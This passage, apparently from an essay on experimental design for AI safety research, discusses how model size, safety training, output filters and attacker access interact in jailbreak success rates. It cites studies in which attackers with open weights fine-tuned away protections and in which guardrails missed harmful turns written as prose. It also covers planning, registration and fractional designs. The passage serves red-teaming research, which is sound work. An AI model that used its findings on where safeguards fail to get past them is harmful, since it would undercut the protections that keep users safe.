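With the curriculum, ASR stayed between 8% and 12% at all three sizes. With DPO, the advantages in the table imply that ASR rose from at most 17% at 1.7B to at least 34% at the two larger sizes. So whether a larger model is easier to jailbreak seems to depend on how its developer trained it.

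The comparison used only one training run per combination. On plain requests, the 8B model trained with the curriculum gave harmful answers 4% of the time in that run, but 13% on average in three other runs with a slightly different split of the data. This makes the claim that the curriculum works equally well at every size doubtful. The 8B copy also came from a different maker than the two smaller ones, and that maker may have removed refusals differently. The evidence for an interaction is stronger between the 1.7B and 4B models, which came from the same maker.

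Other experiments suggest that safety training helps models of different sizes, though by different amounts. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models at four sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted short verdicts on whether the preceding text was safe, either throughout pretraining and post-training or only in post-training. Models trained with the verdicts from the start had the lowest ASR at every size. But among models trained with them only in post-training, the larger ones were better at recognising unsafe text, so part of the advantage of starting early may shrink as size increases.

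The same study shows an interaction between the new method and the attacker's access. When attackers fine-tuned the 1.7B model on harmful examples through a service its provider controlled, ASR was 7%. Without the provider's protections, as with open weights, ASR was 79.5%. Ordinary models exceeded 75% even when the provider mixed some of their original training data into the attacker's data. The new method therefore loses most of its advantage under this attack when the attacker holds the weights.

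*StepSafe* (2026) gives a complete two-by-two result for a guard model, which decides when to interrupt an AI agent.

| Size | ASR before training | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 33.3% | 27.6% |
| 8B | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The trained 8B model had an ASR of 21.7%, higher than the 17.0% predicted by adding the separate effects of size (−10.6 points) and training (−5.7 points). Which factor matters more also depends on the outcome measured. Doubling the size lowered ASR more than training did, but training improved the study's overall score far more (24.5 points, against 7.4 points from doubling the size).

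The effect of guardrails can depend on the model they protect. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents that operated simulated control rooms while attackers tried to mislead them over several messages. At the same settings, a set of guardrails lowered ASR by 16.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers suggest that Claude more often wrote harmful turns as ordinary prose, which the guardrails didn't recognise. That would explain why the guardrails didn't help, but not why ASR rose. Blocking one step may have changed what the agents did next, or the rise may be partly chance. The study covered only two of its four planned scenarios.

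The effect of training can even depend on the decoding method, which selects the words of the response. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), the timing of safety data greatly affected how often GCG attacks succeeded under one safety-oriented decoding method, but had no noticeable effect under the standard one. A study that doesn't vary decoding should at least use the method that deployed systems use.

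### Planning an experiment on a fixed budget

A full factorial design with k factors at L levels each needs Lᵏ combinations, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains. Three factors at two levels need 8, and four factors at three levels need 81. The number of combinations is a poor guide to how much work the experiment takes, because some factors are much easier to vary than others.

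| Factor | What another level requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Running a classifier on saved prompts and responses | Low |
| Access | Running other attacks on the same weights | Low, but higher if attackers fine-tune |
| Safety training | Another round of post-training | Moderate |
| Parameter count | Another pretraining run | High |

Post-training can take little compute even for larger models if researchers train only a small set of added weights. Kumar and colleagues did 45 runs this way on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The runs took 450 to 600 GPU-hours in total, including evaluation, or about 10 to 13 GPU-hours each.

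A researcher with a limited budget could proceed in this order:

1. **Run a pilot.** Attack the systems expected to be weakest and strongest. If both have an ASR near 0% or 100%, choose different attacks before training anything else. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the guard model blocked so much that there was almost no variation left to study.
2. **Reuse existing models.** *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* comes with public weights for safety-trained models of 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. An outsider could test these with several filters without training any model.
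3. **Reuse each base model.** Give every base model each kind of safety training, then test every resulting model under each filter and form of access.
4. **Spend what remains on more base models**, not on extra attack prompts or repeated filter tests.

Suppose a researcher pretrains four base models at each of two sizes and applies each of the two safety treatments to a separate copy of every base model. If the models vary as much as Chang and colleagues' did, and each treatment has the same effect on all base models of a given size, the 95% margins are about 4.3 points for the main effect of size, 2.1 for the main effect of safety data and 4.1 for their interaction. Pretraining different base models for each treatment would widen the interaction's margin to 6.7 points and double the number of pretraining runs.

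Adaptive attacks need a larger budget than fixed ones because the attacker has to search again for each combination. One compromise is to run fixed attacks on every combination and adaptive attacks on the few that matter most to the main question.

The researcher should also register the analysis before seeing the results. Three factors produce seven effects: three main effects, three interactions between pairs and one among all three. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be about 30%. Registration should therefore name:

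- the one or two effects that the study will test, and whether it will measure them in points or ratios
- the combinations, base models and training runs
- the attacks, number of attempts and judge
- the rules for excluding a failed training run
- the comparisons that are only exploratory

*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of how small language models link words to things, is a useful example of when to register a plan. After a pilot, it registered its four hypotheses, statistical tests, thresholds and exact list of training runs before training any more models. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes safety, lists for each claim how many seeds it used, whether registration came before the runs, and whether a person checked the automated judgments. The list also discloses that some of its rules were set after the first seed's result was known.

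### What a smaller design loses

A fractional factorial design saves money by testing only some of the combinations. The cost is that it can't separate certain effects.

| Design | Systems tested | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of three factors | 4 of 8 | Main effects from interactions between two factors |
| Half of four factors | 8 of 16 | Some interactions between two factors from one another |
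| Half of five factors | 16 of 32 | Interactions between two factors from those among three |

*Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) describes the problem in the first row. In the invented example, a researcher could test only these four systems: large with neither safety data nor filter (85%), small with safety data (50%), small with the filter (16%) and large with both (12%). The estimated effect of size would be

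(85 + 12) / 2 − (50 + 16) / 2 = +15.5 points

The other four systems would give an estimate of −24 points, while the true main effect of size is −4.25. Each estimate mixes the effect of size with the interaction between safety data and the filter.

The second design is safer for estimating main effects. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used it to test four components of a coding agent with half the computation. The design would be a poor choice for studying size, safety training, filters and access. It couldn't separate the interaction between size and safety training from the one between filters and access, which is probably large because anyone who holds the weights can switch off the filter. It also wouldn't save any training, since its eight systems still need all four combinations of size and safety training.

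Fractional designs are more useful when several factors require training. Testing every combination of five safety-training choices, with two options each, would take 32 trained models, but a half design would take only 16. This half design is an example of what *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) calls Resolution V, which allows main effects and two-factor interactions to be estimated separately. It works if interactions among three factors are small. They are not small in the invented example, where switching on the filter shrinks the interaction between size and safety data from −25 points to −4.

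### From small models to frontier systems

Most researchers can afford complete experiments only on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. If the effect of safety training depends on model size, their results may not hold for larger models. For example, Kumar and colleagues' curriculum had an advantage of 5 points at 1.7B parameters and over 25 points at 4B, so a researcher who tested it only at 1.7B might have abandoned it.

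Settings chosen for one model size can also fail at another. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested three models from one family with a training method meant to reduce misaligned behavior. The method worked at 120B parameters, where the researchers had tuned it, but it did not work consistently at 30B and had mixed results at 550B. The study did not measure jailbreak resistance, but the same problem could affect safety training. A fair comparison would tune the method at each size with the same budget.

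A smooth trend among small models can mislead too. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, considers how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size. If the total combines several parts that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing part may be negligible in small models and dominate in large ones. For example, suppose the effort for a model with N billion parameters is

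100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5

Effort rises about 3.4-fold from 1B to 10B. At 1,000B, the formula gives an effort of about 34,800, while extending that rate would predict about 4,100.

Canale found signs of such a bend in a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. The computing needed to correct the models' expressed risky dispositions grew slowly with model size over the whole range, but faster among the larger models. This doesn't show that jailbreaks follow the same pattern, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The argument also assumes that every part of the effort grows as a fixed power of size.

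Experiments on small models are better for testing how an effect works than for predicting how large it will be in a frontier system. They can show that a filter hides the benefit of safety training, or that a result depends on the attack. Researchers can be more confident in a finding if the effect has the same direction at several model sizes, and more confident still if they use the smaller models to correctly predict the size of the effect in the largest one before testing it.

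### What developers and embedded evaluators could test

A developer can test combinations that it never releases. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic compared versions of a system, including a "helpful-only" model without safety training, on prompts from its red-teaming.

| System | ASR |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| With an input filter | 2% |
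| With input and output filters | 0.5% |

This suggests that the filters lowered ASR much more than safety training did, at least for these prompts. But the comparison covers only four of the six combinations of two kinds of training and three filter settings, so it can't show how much safety training adds once the filters are on. The helpful-only model's ASR was also only 16%, so safety training had few successful attacks to prevent.

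A developer could test the missing combinations, then repeat the test with a second model size. If the company allowed it, so could an embedded evaluator, an outside expert with access inside the company. The full experiment would use a small and a large model from one generation, with a helpful-only and a safety-trained version of each, and would test each version with the production filters on and off. The evaluator could assign red-teamers at random to the eight resulting systems.

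Company records would show whether the two model sizes had the same safety training. If the training differed, the company could start from a saved base model and repeat the post-training with matched data.

Even a developer is unlikely to pretrain a frontier model several times, so it would have to estimate chance variation by training smaller models repeatedly. It could publish that estimate with the eight ASRs and the ratio between the two model sizes, without disclosing either parameter count.
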